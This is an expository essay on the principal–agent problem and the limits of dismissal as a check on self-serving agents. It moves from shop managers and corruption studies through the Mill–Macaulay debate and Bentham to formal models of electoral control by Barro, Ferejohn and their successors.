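# Why agents who can be dismissed still pursue their own interests

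## Principals, agents and what the threat of dismissal can do

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts on another's behalf to serve that other person's interests instead of their own. It arises wherever people delegate, as when shareholders leave a company to its directors or citizens leave public money to officials. Economists call the party that wants the task done the principal and the party that does it the agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a system. The principal usually keeps the power to end the agent's role, whether by a vote, a firing, a replacement or a switch. Dismissal here means any of these. Agents who know they could be dismissed often pursue their own interests anyway.

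Adam Smith raised this concern in 1776, long before economists had terms for it. He wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would never watch over it with "the same anxious vigilance" that partners give to their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) quoted that passage at the start of *Theory of the Firm*, the paper in which they defined agency costs.

### An owner and her manager

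Suppose a woman owns a shop in a town where she does not live. She hires a manager, who orders the stock, runs the till and sends her accounts every month. She is the principal and he is the agent. In Jensen and Meckling's definition, the relationship has to involve "delegating some decision making authority". That authority gives the manager room to cheat her, but he would not be much use if he had to telephone her before every order.

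The manager is also accountable to her. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter that first appeared in 1999, sets two conditions for accountability. Both sides must understand that the agent is obliged to act on the principal's behalf, and the principal must have the power to sanction or reward him for how he does it. Monthly accounts alone would not make the manager accountable. Lagunes (2017), writing about corruption in government, distinguishes answerability, which auditors and public records promote, from enforcement, and argues that answerability works only if wrongdoers risk punishment.

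Two gaps in the owner's knowledge weaken the threat of dismissal. She cannot see whether the manager opens on time or haggles with suppliers, a problem economists call hidden action or moral hazard. There is also hidden information, meaning things he knows and she does not, such as what local customers would buy, which supplier pays rebates, and whether he is honest. A camera over the till would help her check his hours, but it would not show what the shop could have sold under a better manager.

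The owner sees the profits, but these depend on chance as well as on her manager's effort, so a bad quarter may mean an idle manager or a closed road. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the standard account of this problem. In its model, the principal observes only the outcome, not the agent's action. The owner could tie her manager's pay to profits, but then his pay would depend on luck as well as effort, which a cautious man dislikes. In the paper's worked example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. If the principal could observe effort, the best arrangement would have him supply 1 unit of it. When she sees only the running time, the best contract gets half a unit, and a measure of the two sides' combined welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmstrom also proved that any further information about the action, however imperfect, can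 make both sides better off. The owner could, for example, check the takings of the shop next door. If the road closure reduced those too, her manager is probably not to blame.

The principal's loss from delegating is called the agency cost. Jensen and Meckling define it as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the "residual loss", the harm that remains despite both. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) cites surveys of retailers by the accountants Arthur Young and Company that give some idea of the amounts. In 1985, 168 large American retailers spent an average of 0.42% of sales on security. In a survey of 113 retailers a year or so later, missing stock came to 1.8% of sales, and employee theft accounted for 42% of it, or about 0.76% of sales. The comparison is rough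 because the security budgets were also aimed at shoplifters, but the employee theft that still occurred seems to have cost more than the effort to prevent it.

An agency rent is what an agent gains, beyond the least that would have secured his service, because the principal cannot see everything he does. Suppose the manager would have taken the job for 30,000 a year, which he could earn elsewhere. The owner pays him 40,000, because he would not much mind losing the job if he could easily get an equally good one. The extra 10,000 is an agency rent, and so is anything he takes unnoticed. CORE Econ's *Citizens and elected leaders as principals and agents*, a textbook chapter, lists such a rent with monitoring and replacement as the employer's means of control. It describes the same means in a democracy, where politicians want to stay in office for the salary and prestige.

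### Sanctioning and selection

An owner who dismisses a manager after profits collapse may be punishing him. This is called sanctioning, and the prospect of it gives a manager a reason to behave before any dismissal, and gives his successor the same reason afterwards. She may instead be replacing him because she expects somebody else to do better, whatever he deserves, which is called selection.

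Selection can work only if managers differ and their results provide some evidence of the difference. Suppose 60% of candidates are faithful, and a faithful manager has a bad quarter 20% of the time, while a self-serving one has a bad quarter half the time. After one bad quarter, the chance that the owner has a faithful manager drops from 60% to 37.5%. A new candidate is then a better choice, if changing managers causes her little expense or disruption.

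Sanctioning does not require managers to differ, but if all candidates were alike, a new manager would be no improvement. An owner who looks only ahead would then have no reason to go to the expense of replacing the current one. He could work this out too, so he would not believe her threat to dismiss him. Differences between candidates make the threat more credible, because an owner who suspects that her manager is bad wants to replace him anyway.

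Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, model dismissal both as a threat that disciplines politicians and as a way of sorting good ones from bad. In each period voters see an incumbent's past performance, which reflects effort imperfectly, and keep or replace him. Some politicians are good types who always exert effort; the rest are opportunists who value office and dislike work. If effort is not very burdensome, performance reflects it precisely and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even the opportunists work in every period. But the same conditions also allow equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking forever. If conditions are too poor for full discipline, every equilibrium eventually settles on a good type whom voters keep forever. Dismissal can therefore help voters select good politicians even when the threat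 of it is too weak to discipline anyone. This result requires that the pool of politicians include some good types and that replacing an incumbent be easy for voters, and settling on a good type may take a long time.

### When diverging pays

The sanctioning side comes down to simple arithmetic. Let the manager have some way of diverging, that is, of serving himself at the owner's expense: he might pay a friend's firm for deliveries that never arrive. Write g for what he gains by it and p for the chance that the owner finds out and acts. D is the value of the post, meaning how much better off he is in the job than out of it, and F is any other penalty, such as a fine or a lawsuit. If he stays faithful he keeps D. If he diverges he has g, keeps D with probability 1 − p, and pays F with probability p. He does better by diverging when g + (1 − p)D − pF is greater than D, which simplifies to:

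**g > p(D + F)**

In this example, with all sums in thousands, the manager's rent is 10 a year and he expects to stay ten years, so D is 100 (ignoring that later money is worth less than money now). The false deliveries would bring him 12, the owner has a one-in-ten chance of catching him, and the only penalty is dismissal, so g = 12, p = 0.1 and F = 0. His expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is less than his gain, so he diverges. If he also faced a further penalty of 30, his expected loss would be 0.1 × 130 = 13, which is more than his gain, and he would leave the money alone. The economics of crime uses the same reasoning. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) treats a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine as an expected punishment of $100.

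The words "and acts" in the definition of p matter because discovery does not always lead to punishment. *Corruption Lecture*, Olken's slides for a course at MIT, describes his field experiment on village road projects in Indonesia. In randomly chosen villages, he raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to certainty. Missing expenditure on the main items fell from about 28% to 19%, a real improvement, but one might have hoped for something nearer zero when an audit was certain. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited. Most of what they reported was bad procedure, such as missing receipts or irregular tenders, which rarely proves theft, so the chance of punishment stayed well below one even though the chance of discovery had risen to one.

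Because p multiplies D, high pay does not deter corruption when nobody checks for it. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tested this in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires, using the prices paid for basic supplies as a sign of kickbacks. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of the 1996–97 crackdown, then rose again to 10% below their original level. Higher pay for purchasing staff made no difference while auditing was most intense, presumably because hardly anyone would take the risk at any wage. In the later phase, when auditing was moderate, higher pay was associated with lower prices. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief that draws on hospital research of this kind, concludes that raising wages is likely to be ineffective where corruption generally goes unpunished.

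By the same arithmetic, an owner who wants to deter a gain of 12 by dismissal alone must make the post worth 120 if she catches one fraud in ten, but only 24 if she catches half of them. Making F very large instead would save on both wages and checking. In the simplest model that Dickens and colleagues examine, a firm should have each worker post a large bond, keep the bond of anyone it catches, and spend nothing on monitoring. Hardly any firm does this. A firm that holds a worker's bond has a motive to accuse him falsely. English and American courts also refuse to enforce contract penalties that exceed the loss suffered, whereas they generally treat firing a known shirker as a legitimate business decision. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from D.

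D can also include future theft, because a manager who expects to steal for years would lose that income if dismissed. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, measured this effect in India's employment guarantee scheme, where a rise in the statutory wage increased what officials could expect to steal later. The officials became more careful about what they stole now, and this "golden goose" effect reduced the total impact of the wage rise on theft by roughly 64%.

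### Where the threat gives out

An agent who is about to leave loses nothing if he is dismissed. If the manager has decided to retire next month, D is 0, and even with F at 30 his expected loss is only 3 against a gain of 12. The owner would need a penalty of 120 to deter him. He also knows his plans before she does, so she may not realize that the threat of dismissal no longer works. One remedy is to withhold a benefit that he collects only if his record is clean. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies this kind of reasoning to the pensions of state and local police in the United States. Private firms are more limited in using this remedy because, as Dickens and colleagues note, the law requires their pensions to vest after a certain number of years.

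A manager can gain by cheating even when he is certain to be caught, if the sum is large enough. With p at 1, the most that the owner can take from her manager is D + F, or 130. If he can empty the business account of 150 and get away with the money, he comes out ahead. (If she can recover the money, F grows by the same amount and he no longer gains.) Dismissal is also the same penalty for a small fraud as for a big one. Stigler remarks that a thief who would lose his hand for taking five dollars might just as well take $5,000. A manager who has decided to cheat has much the same incentive, except that bigger sums are easier to notice.

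Severity can also backfire. Suppose the owner decides to fire the manager after any poor year, whatever the cause, and bad luck alone produces a poor year about one year in four. An honest manager can now expect to keep the job for about four years, not ten, and D falls from 100 to 40. With F still at 30, the expected loss from cheating is 0.1 × 70 = 7, so the manager who used to resist a gain of 12 no longer has a selfish reason to. Strictly, the extra risk that cheating brings is what deters him, and that extra risk shrinks if honest managers are fired too. For the same reason, Stigler thinks, convicting the innocent encourages crime. Kartik and colleagues see a similar danger in government offices, where the habit of replacing officials can become self-fulfilling because officials who don't expect a good record to save them don't work for one.

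### Agents who do not calculate

The inequality describes someone who weighs a gain against a risk, but many people don't do this, or do it badly. A manager may not know what p is, or may take the gain on impulse. Other managers would not cheat the owner even if she never checked the books again. Hollinger and Clark found in 1983, as Dickens and colleagues report, that about 30% of retail employees stole merchandise or misused their discounts. Of the other 70%, some were presumably afraid of losing their jobs and some were just honest, but the inequality cannot be used to work out how many were in each group. One could account for honesty by subtracting the discomfort of guilt from g, but the inequality would then explain nothing, because it would fit any behaviour.

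This makes evidence that seems to support the model hard to interpret. Clara Xiaoling Chen and Tatiana Sandino found less employee theft at convenience stores that paid more than similar jobs in the same region, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Higher retail wages correlate with lower levels of employee theft*. A larger D should have this effect. But the researchers also suggest that well-paid workers may steal less in return for generous treatment, or that better pay may attract more honest people. In either case, the threat of dismissal would have little to do with the result. The reduction in theft alone covered about 39% of the cost of the higher pay.

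Heavy penalties can also offend faithful agents. Dickens and colleagues suspect that this keeps firms from relying on such penalties more than the law does, since many workers do more than the job requires with no visible incentive, and measures aimed at a few cheats may antagonise the rest. They think that quietly dismissing the few who cheat deters theft better than harsher methods because it gives less offence to workers who would never have stolen.

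## James Mill's proposal to keep representatives honest by short terms

In his *Essay on Government* (1820), James Mill argued that lawmakers would behave well if they held power only briefly and then had to live under their own laws. Mill was a Scottish philosopher, the father of John Stuart Mill and the chief ally of Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism and judged laws by whether they promoted the greatest happiness of the greatest number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, Tories and Whigs thought the essay dangerously democratic, while many utilitarians complained that it would give too few people the vote. Its most famous critic was Thomas Babington Macaulay, a 28-year-old Whig who wrote three articles against Mill and his defenders in 1829. The articles are collected in Macaulay's *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*.

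### From self-interest to short terms

Mill starts from the claim that everyone seeks pleasure and avoids pain. Work is painful, so people will live off the work of others if nothing stops them. Government exists to stop them, and somebody has to hold the power to do it.

Whoever holds that power has the same desires as everybody else. As Mill put it, "when a man is called a king he does not change his nature". If people in general take what they can from one another, kings and ruling aristocracies will take what they can from their subjects. Mill thought it strictly followed that unchecked rulers would leave their subjects only the bare means of subsistence and keep them in terror.

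The community as a whole has no wish to plunder itself, but it cannot spend its days governing. It can instead choose representatives to keep the government in check. Mill says they need enough power to do this and must have the same interests as the community, which he calls an "identity of interests". Without it, they would be one more set of rulers, and so would whoever chooses them. In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on the “sinister interests” of those who wield political power*, he writes that anyone with power over others "will make use of it for an evil purpose". He applies this to a man who could pick the representatives by himself, so the electorate had to be large.

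Representatives still have power while they serve. Mill's remedy is to limit how long they keep it, which he calls "the only security of which the nature of the case admits". A representative comes from the people and expects to go back to them. He gains from bad government during his term, and afterwards he suffers from it like anyone else. Suppose a bad law would bring him 10 a year in office and lose him 1 a year for the twenty years he expects to live afterwards. With a one-year term he gains 10 and loses 20, so he votes against the law. With a five-year term he gains 50 and still loses only 20, so he votes for it.

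This has two advantages over the threat of dismissal. Mill's representative has most to fear when he is about to leave, whereas the shop manager who was about to retire had nothing to fear from his employer. A bad law also hurts the representative whether or not anyone knows he voted for it. James Madison had used a similar argument in the *Federalist Papers* more than thirty years earlier. He expected members of the House of Representatives to keep in mind that they must "descend to the level from which they were raised", unless they served faithfully enough to win another term.

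The prospect of returning to private life does less to restrain a representative who is confident of re-election, because he does not expect to return soon. It also deters only the kinds of misrule that hurt each citizen badly. If a contractor pays a representative 500 to approve a contract that overcharges a million taxpayers by a million in total, the representative's own share of the loss is 1, so he still gains however short his term is. Mill argued for a wide franchise partly on the ground that if a majority were twice as large as the minority it oppressed, each oppressor would get only half the benefit of oppressing one man. He does not seem to have noticed that each person's share of the losses from corruption also shrinks when more people bear them.

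### Macaulay's attack

Macaulay objected that the representatives could abolish the short terms. By Mill's own reasoning, they become an aristocracy once elected, with an interest opposed to the community's. Macaulay asked why they should not then pass a law extending their term from one year to ten, or declare themselves senators for life. A constitution might forbid this without the consent of a special convention, but the convention's members would also have power, so Mill's principles would apply to them too. Each check would need another check. Macaulay concluded that frequent elections were, on Mill's premises, "no security at all".

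Mill did not expect legislators to extend their own terms. He thought fear of resistance and disgrace would stop them, and that the same fears restrain kings, though less strongly. He may have underestimated the risk. In 1716 a British Parliament that the law limited to three years raised the limit to seven, for itself and later parliaments.

Macaulay directed most of his attack at Mill's method of deducing politics from self-interest. He argued that if "self-interest" covers everything a person might want, then people always follow it, but we can't use that to predict what they will do, since one man will go without dinner to add a shilling to a hundred thousand pounds and another will risk his life to save an enemy. If the word covers only desires that people satisfy at others' expense, the claim would be useful for prediction, but it is false. Macaulay thought Mill reached his conclusions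 by shifting from the first meaning to the second.

Macaulay used Mill's own words to reach the opposite conclusion, to show how little such deductions prove. In another essay Mill had written that hardly anyone can bear the strong disapproval of other people, and that people disapprove of whatever hurts them. Since rulers avoid pain, Macaulay reasoned, no ruler will ever hurt the people. He believed neither this conclusion nor Mill's. People have motives both to injure their neighbours and to please them, and he thought only experience could show which would prevail under a given government. Mill himself had admitted that the Danes, under an absolute king, were as well governed as any people in Europe.

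Macaulay also saw that fear of resistance does not restrain rulers from every abuse. People will rise against an outrage, but they may put up for decades with a law that harms each of them a little. He wrote that the English aristocracy was strong enough to keep up the game laws and the corn laws, which served landowners, but that if it passed a law allowing rich gentlemen to flog labourers at whim, the first flogging would end the aristocracy.

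### The utilitarians' reply

The *Westminster Review*, the utilitarians' journal, answered Macaulay twice. He took the first reply for Bentham's work, and admitted in a postscript that he had been wrong; Liberty Fund's *Mill-Macaulay Debate on Government* attributes it to T. Perronet Thompson. The reviewer maintained that the king of Denmark was no real despot, because his people would turn on him as soon as he behaved like Caligula. As for the good opinion of others, he thought that people do not care about the opinion of those they are used to wronging, any more than a diner cares what oysters think of him. (Macaulay replied that this assumes what the reviewer had to prove, namely that rulers will wrong the people in the first place.)

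In the second reply, the reviewer pointed out that Mill had predicted plunder and terror only where "nothing checks" a ruler. Macaulay gave the good answer that a ball would roll for ever if nothing checked it, but to know where it will stop we have to measure the friction. If some checks work even on kings, a theory of government ought to say what they are and how strong they are, and Mill's did not.

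The reviewer also argued that a ruler who calculated properly would govern well, since he might always be the one his subjects made "a terrible example of". He called it unfair to cite the thief who happened to escape hanging. In the notation of the shop example, he was saying that p and F are larger than rulers suppose. Macaulay replied that the gain may be larger still. He imagined a thief who expects to be hanged within a year, but prefers one year of fine clothes and good dinners to a long life of breaking stones. Charles II might have defended his own pleasures in the same way.

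Mill answered in 1835, in a book directed at another Whig, Sir James Mackintosh. He repeated that rulers act mainly, if not exclusively, from self-interest, and that the only security is to make their interests identical with those of the people they represent. John Stuart Mill thought his father should have said that he was writing an argument for parliamentary reform, not a scientific treatise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mill probably could not have said this, because he believed that any reform worth having must rest on a scientific theory of politics. *James Mill on the Conditions of Good Government* draws on his writings from before 1820 to argue that he saw identity of interests as one of several conditions of good government and chose to concentrate on it.

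Some of Mill's argument is still sound. His first premise is false as a law of human nature but reasonable as a precaution, because somebody who designs an office cannot know who will hold it and should allow for a selfish person. His second step, that rulers will exploit the ruled, is true as a tendency, though its strength depends on the checks they face. The weakest step is the identity of interests, which holds for harms that fall heavily on everyone but not for favours, bribes and jobs for relatives, where a few people gain and the loss is spread over many. Mill also assumed such identities too easily. He would have denied women the vote on the grounds that their interests were included in those of their fathers or husbands, and his son called the passage the worst he ever wrote. William Thompson pointed out in 1825 that Mill's premises led to the opposite conclusion, since they gave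 no reason to trust husbands with unchecked power either.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter dismissed Mill's essay as "unrelieved nonsense". Brian Barry was kinder. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he wondered whether the essay simplified any more than the economics of Mill's friend David Ricardo, which later economists had refined, whereas Mill's theory had no successors until the 1950s and 1960s. The theorists who followed mostly gave up the idea that politicians would share the public's interests, and asked instead what voters could get from selfish politicians who wanted to keep their jobs. In Ferejohn's model, for example, voters can only re-elect politicians or remove them.

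### Bentham's additional securities

Macaulay noticed that Bentham agreed with him about reputation. In his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham had written that sympathy always gives people a motive to consider the happiness of others, and that the love of reputation does so on most occasions. In his later constitutional writings, Bentham tried to put the love of reputation to use.

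Bentham's *Constitutional Code*, whose first volume he published in 1830, provides for yearly elections. Bentham did not want the public to have to wait even a year, so electors could also petition at any time to remove officials, including ministers and judges. This makes it more likely that an official whose misconduct is discovered will be dismissed. It also means that officials cannot safely misbehave just after an election in the hope that voters will forget.

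Bentham thought removability was not enough, because people cannot remove an official for something they have not heard about. "Without publicity, all other checks are insufficient," he wrote of judges in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), and he took the same view of government generally. The *Code* requires officials to keep detailed records and to publish most of them. An official who is removed can still keep whatever he has already taken, so Bentham also wanted the courts to be able to punish him.

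Bentham gave the job of reading the records to what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal, an imaginary court made up of everyone who follows public business and passes judgment on it. Newspapers collect much of its evidence, and its punishment is the loss of reputation. It can operate even where nobody has the power to dismiss the ruler. In the early 1820s Bentham drafted *Securities Against Misrule* for Tripoli, whose people could not vote out their pasha, and in that work he relied heavily on publicity and a newspaper.

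Bentham summed up his attitude to officials in the rule that a constitution should minimise confidence, meaning that it should leave as little as possible to trust. He accepted that officials need some power to do their work, but he wanted them to use it where others could see it. This goes well beyond Mill, who had hoped that a man with the right interests would not need much watching.

### Who writes the account

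The public still has to learn what officials are doing, and often it learns this from the officials themselves. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, a paper on democratic theory, treats such reporting as part of accountability. He distinguishes two meanings of the term. In "forensic accountability", a person answers before a court or similar body for breaking an existing standard, as when a tribunal tries a former tyrant. In "agent-accountability", a person answers to someone whose business he has been doing. In Waldron's example, a client may demand a full account from the realtor (estate agent) who is buying a house for him, and may dismiss the realtor if the account does not satisfy him.

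The client also decides what counts as good work, and does not have to show that the realtor broke a rule. Similarly, voters can remove a government that has done nothing illegal, and they can judge it by their own interests or by how it treats other people. Waldron thinks that citizens are owed an account even when they trust their rulers completely and have no thought of removing them. He disagrees with Fearon, who calls a relationship accountable only if the principal can impose sanctions.

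Waldron holds that the agent must provide the information and make it understandable. A realtor, for example, cannot tell his client to go and find out for himself. Waldron calls it "simple insolence" when officials refuse to explain what they have been doing, and he criticises political scientists for treating the public's ignorance as a brute fact instead of as the result of misconduct by the people who keep it ignorant.

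He is surely right about who is at fault, but this does not help a principal who has no other source of information. The shop manager who pays for deliveries that never arrive also writes the monthly accounts, and he lists the deliveries in them. Whatever standard the owner judges him by, she has to apply it to his figures. The threat of dismissal therefore depends on a probability that he can change. If honest books would give her an even chance of finding him out, his expected loss would be 50, and he would not risk it for a gain of 12. By writing the books carefully, he reduces the chance to one in ten and the expected loss to 10, which is less than his gain.

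The owner would notice if her manager sent no accounts at all, and could dismiss him for that. She is less likely to notice accounts that look complete but are false. A tribunal is often better placed to detect them, because it can usually call witnesses and demand documents. Fixed standards also help, because an auditor can establish that a receipt is missing without knowing anything about the grocery trade. But a tribunal can only enforce the standards it has. A manager with perfect receipts may still be lazy, and only the owner can dismiss him for that.

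The two kinds of accountability can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. Waldron describes how ancient Athens required officials to undergo an audit, the *euthynai*, when they left office, and heard any complaints against them. The city chose many of these officials by lot, so they had no re-election to lose, but they knew they would be audited.

Modern voters have a harder task than most principals because their agents are more powerful than they are. A king who suspects his tax collector can send soldiers to seize the books, but voters have to rely on a free press, legislative committees and freedom-of-information laws, and the government has a good deal of influence over all of these.

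## Ferejohn's model of voters who can only re-elect or remove

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, worked out how much voters could get from an official if they could only re-elect or remove him, with no help from auditors, courts or forfeited pensions. He did not assume Mill's identity of interests. His politicians want the rewards of office and dislike work, and they are all alike, so voters who remove one get another just like him. The threat of removal still makes these politicians work some of the time, but they profit from knowing things that voters don't.

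### A limit on graft

Ferejohn started from an older model in which voters see everything that matters. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, imagined an officeholder who spends more public money than any voter wants. He overpays contractors, and they return part of the money as campaign contributions, lecture fees or business for his law firm. Voters know how much he spends, and they set a limit and re-elect him if he keeps to it.

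If voters set too strict a limit, the incumbent will take all he can at once and accept defeat. Suppose he could pocket at most 100 a year, his salary equals what he would earn elsewhere, a term lasts four years, and he discounts future income at 5% a year. The chance to take 100 a year in his next term is then worth about 82 a year to him now. He will give up at most 82 a year to get it, so voters have to let him keep at least 18 a year.

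Two-year terms would cut the 18 to about 9.5 under Barro's formula, because the punishment would come sooner. Unlike Mill's argument for short terms, this one does not require the politician to suffer under his own laws. A salary 10 a year above his outside earnings would cut the 18 to about 10, because he would have more to lose. Barro thought the public would generally be willing to pay politicians more than the minimum that attracts candidates.

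In his last term this politician, like the shop manager about to retire, takes the full 100. Barro suggested that parties could help by finding good appointments for retiring officeholders who had behaved well. Ferejohn pointed out that a known last term also affects the terms before it. If voters know which term will be a politician's last, they will not elect him to it. He then has no chance of re-election to motivate him in the term before, so they should not elect him to that one either, and so on back to the first. Ferejohn avoided this by assuming that no career has a known end. He suggested thinking of the competitors as parties, which last indefinitely and can discipline their own retiring members.

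### Effort and luck

Ferejohn then assumed that voters know much less. At the start of each term, the official sees how favourable conditions are, measured by a number θ between 0, where nothing he does will help, and 1, where conditions are perfect. He then chooses how much effort to make, a. Voters see only his performance, aθ, and re-elect him if it reaches a target K. A performance of 0.4 might come from an effort of 0.8 when θ is 0.5, or from an effort of 0.4 when θ is 1.

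Suppose holding office is worth 1 per term to the official, and each unit of effort reduces his payoff by 1. His discount factor is 0.9, meaning he values a benefit next term at 0.9 of the same benefit now. All values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely, there is no upper limit on effort, and an official who loses office never returns.

Extra work earns the official nothing, so he either makes an effort of exactly K/θ, which just meets the target, or does no work at all. Let V be the value of the post at the start of a term, before he has seen the conditions. Re-election is then worth 0.9V to him, and he will work for it only if K/θ is no greater than that. He therefore gives up when conditions are worse than the cutoff θ* = K/(0.9V).

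Voters choose K. A higher target gives them more whenever the official meets it, but he meets it less often. In terms of the cutoff, they get 0.9V × θ* with probability 1 − θ*. If we treat V as a fixed number, this is largest when θ* is 1/2, which is Ferejohn's answer: ask for a performance that the official will deliver half the time, and ask for the same one every term. V comes from adding up what the official expects. He gets 1 for the term, he has an even chance of keeping the post, and his effort costs him on average K × ln 2, or about 0.69K:

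**V = 1 + ½(0.9V) − 0.69K, where K = ½(0.9V)**

The solution is V = 1.16 and K = 0.52. Re-election is worth 0.9 × 1.16, or 1.04, and the official behaves as follows:

| Conditions (θ) | Effort needed to reach 0.52 | What he does | Effort he would have made but is spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.74 | Nothing, and loses office | none |
| 0.50 | 1.04 | Just meets the target | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | Meets the target | 0.35 |
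| 1.00 | 0.52 | Meets the target | 0.52 |

Voters lose in both poor and good conditions. In poor conditions the official will not make an effort of 1.74 to save something worth 1.04, so voters get nothing from him and remove him, although his successor would have done the same. In perfect conditions he can meet the target with half the effort he would have made at θ = 1/2, and the effort he saves is slack. Voters would like to raise the target in good times, but only he knows when times are good, and he has an incentive to say they are bad.

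The slack is a large agency rent. If voters could see θ, they could demand an effort of 0.9 every term, which the official would be just willing to supply. The voters' average return would then be 0.45 a term, compared with 0.26 under the constant target.

### Parties and divided voters

Ferejohn found that voters can ask for better performance when office is worth more. In the example, doubling the value of a term doubles the target. But officials can also raise the value of office by stealing, so that value may well be higher than voters would like.

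The threat also weakens if losing office is only temporary. If there are two parties and the loser returns as soon as the other one fails, defeat is much less damaging, and with the numbers above the target falls from 0.52 to about 0.34. Ferejohn concluded that voters do better with many small parties, or by punishing individual candidates and never taking them back. This conclusion depends on his assumption that all politicians are alike. He acknowledged that it might not hold if parties develop reputations that voters can learn from, as real parties may.

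A greater danger is that voters want different things. Suppose there are three districts, and each will vote for the official only if he gives it services worth 10. He needs two of them, so he serves two and ignores the third. If the third district asks for 9 instead, he will serve it in place of one of the others. The district he drops then has to lower its own demand, and the process ends only when every demand is zero. Ferejohn proved that an official facing voters like these can do nothing and still keep his post.

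Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the official by the total he produces rather than by their own share of it. There was already evidence that many people vote according to the national economy rather than their own finances, which had puzzled researchers who expected voters to be selfish. Ferejohn thought his result might help explain this voting pattern, though he did not know how voters would come to agree on a common standard.

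### A mistake in the original solution

Ferejohn's paper had more than three thousand citations by the time Gieczewski and Li (2023) corrected an error in it, in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Ferejohn treated V, the value of the post, as fixed, but it depends on the targets that the official will face later. If voters lower the target for the fifth term, that term becomes more attractive, and officials will work harder in the first four to reach it. Ferejohn's calculation left out this benefit, so the voters in his model set their targets too high.

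The best rule becomes more lenient over time. Gieczewski and Li give the cutoffs for the case of evenly spread conditions and proportional effort costs, and the targets follow from their formula:

| Term | Cutoff θ* | Target K | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.47 | 62% |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.42 | 66% |
| Long run | 0.32 | 0.40 | 68% |
| Original constant rule | 0.50 | 0.52 | 50% |

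The first target is higher than Ferejohn's because re-election now leads to easier targets later. The terms in the table count from the start of the arrangement, not from an official's arrival, so someone who first takes office in the tenth term immediately faces the easy target. This oddity follows from Ferejohn's assumption that voters look only at the calendar and the latest result.

The correction changes the form of the solution more than it changes the voters' welfare. Total performance over all terms, with later terms discounted, is about 2.78 under the best rule and 2.61 under the original one. A constant target of about 0.43 would give voters 2.75, so they could get most of the improvement without a rule that grows more lenient.

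Gieczewski and Li point out that voters in this model are better off because standards fall year after year, and describe the decline as the result of the voters' "deal with the devil". An observer who saw only the decline might think that voters had grown tired of democracy.

Voters also have to be willing to follow the rule on election day. In this model they are, but only because the outcome makes no difference to them. The official's performance is already in the past, his replacement would be no better or worse, and future officials will not change their behaviour if voters make an exception. Voters therefore lose nothing by following the rule, whatever it is, but even a slight preference for one candidate could lead them to break it.

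### Jobs for life

Voters can go further in rewarding early work with later comfort if they can remember an official's whole career. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022) studies this case under simpler conditions than Ferejohn's. Effort is productive in some terms, but in others the official fails whatever he does. Voters cannot tell whether a failure came from bad luck or idleness.

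If officials are patient and effort is only a small burden to them, a simple fixed rule gets as much work from them as possible. Otherwise the best rule is based on a running score. A newcomer who fails in his first term loses office. After that, each success raises an official's score and each failure lowers it, and an official with a high enough score can survive a failure. After enough successes in a row, voters promise to re-elect him forever, and they keep that promise even though he then stops working.

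This may be the best voters can do because permanent security is worth so much to officials. With the numbers used above, a job for life with no work would be worth 10, compared with 1.16 for the post under Ferejohn's rule. Officials will do a lot of work for a chance at such a job. Voters benefit from that work early on and lose out only later, once an official has had the necessary run of successes and can stop working.

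When that day comes, voters would like to deny him his reward. He is not entrenched in the usual sense, since they could still remove him at any election. But removing him would only replace one idle official with a series of them. His successors would no longer believe in rewards and would expect voters to remove them whatever they did, so they would do nothing.

This protection is fragile, since voters could agree to forget the broken promise and offer a newcomer the original terms. Acharya and colleagues therefore also looked at arrangements that survive such renegotiation. Under these, no official ever becomes completely secure, but officials still become safer as their successes add up, and they still work hardest when their jobs are most at risk. This version seems more believable, because voters are unlikely to keep promises made decades earlier. Permanent security also disappears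 if officials are likely to leave for attractive jobs outside politics.

Acharya and colleagues conclude that a politician's secure seat does not prove that voters have failed to hold him to account, because it may be his reward for having served them well. It may also result from gerrymandering or a weak opposition, and one would have to look at his early career to know which.

### Can voters keep their threats?

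Fearon objected that elections do not work like this, because candidates differ and voters look ahead. Suppose an official delivers 0.50 when the target was 0.52, but voters think he is slightly more capable than his challenger. They then have good reason to re-elect him. He can foresee this, so the threat of removal does not push him to meet the target. Voters in Ferejohn's model carry out that threat because they are indifferent between the candidates, and any difference, however small, gives them another basis for choosing.

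Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) reply that voters can punish and select in the same act if only some politicians are tempted to shirk. Voters are then like the shop owner who wants to replace a manager she suspects.

Suppose a fifth of politicians are devoted and meet the target whenever θ is at least 0.3, while the rest give up when θ is below 0.5. Devoted officials then miss the target 30% of the time and the others miss it half the time. After a miss, the chance that the official is devoted falls from 20% to 13%, which makes him a worse choice than a newcomer. After a success, it rises to 26%. Voters therefore remove officials who miss the target and re-elect those who meet it, just as they would if they wanted to punish failure.

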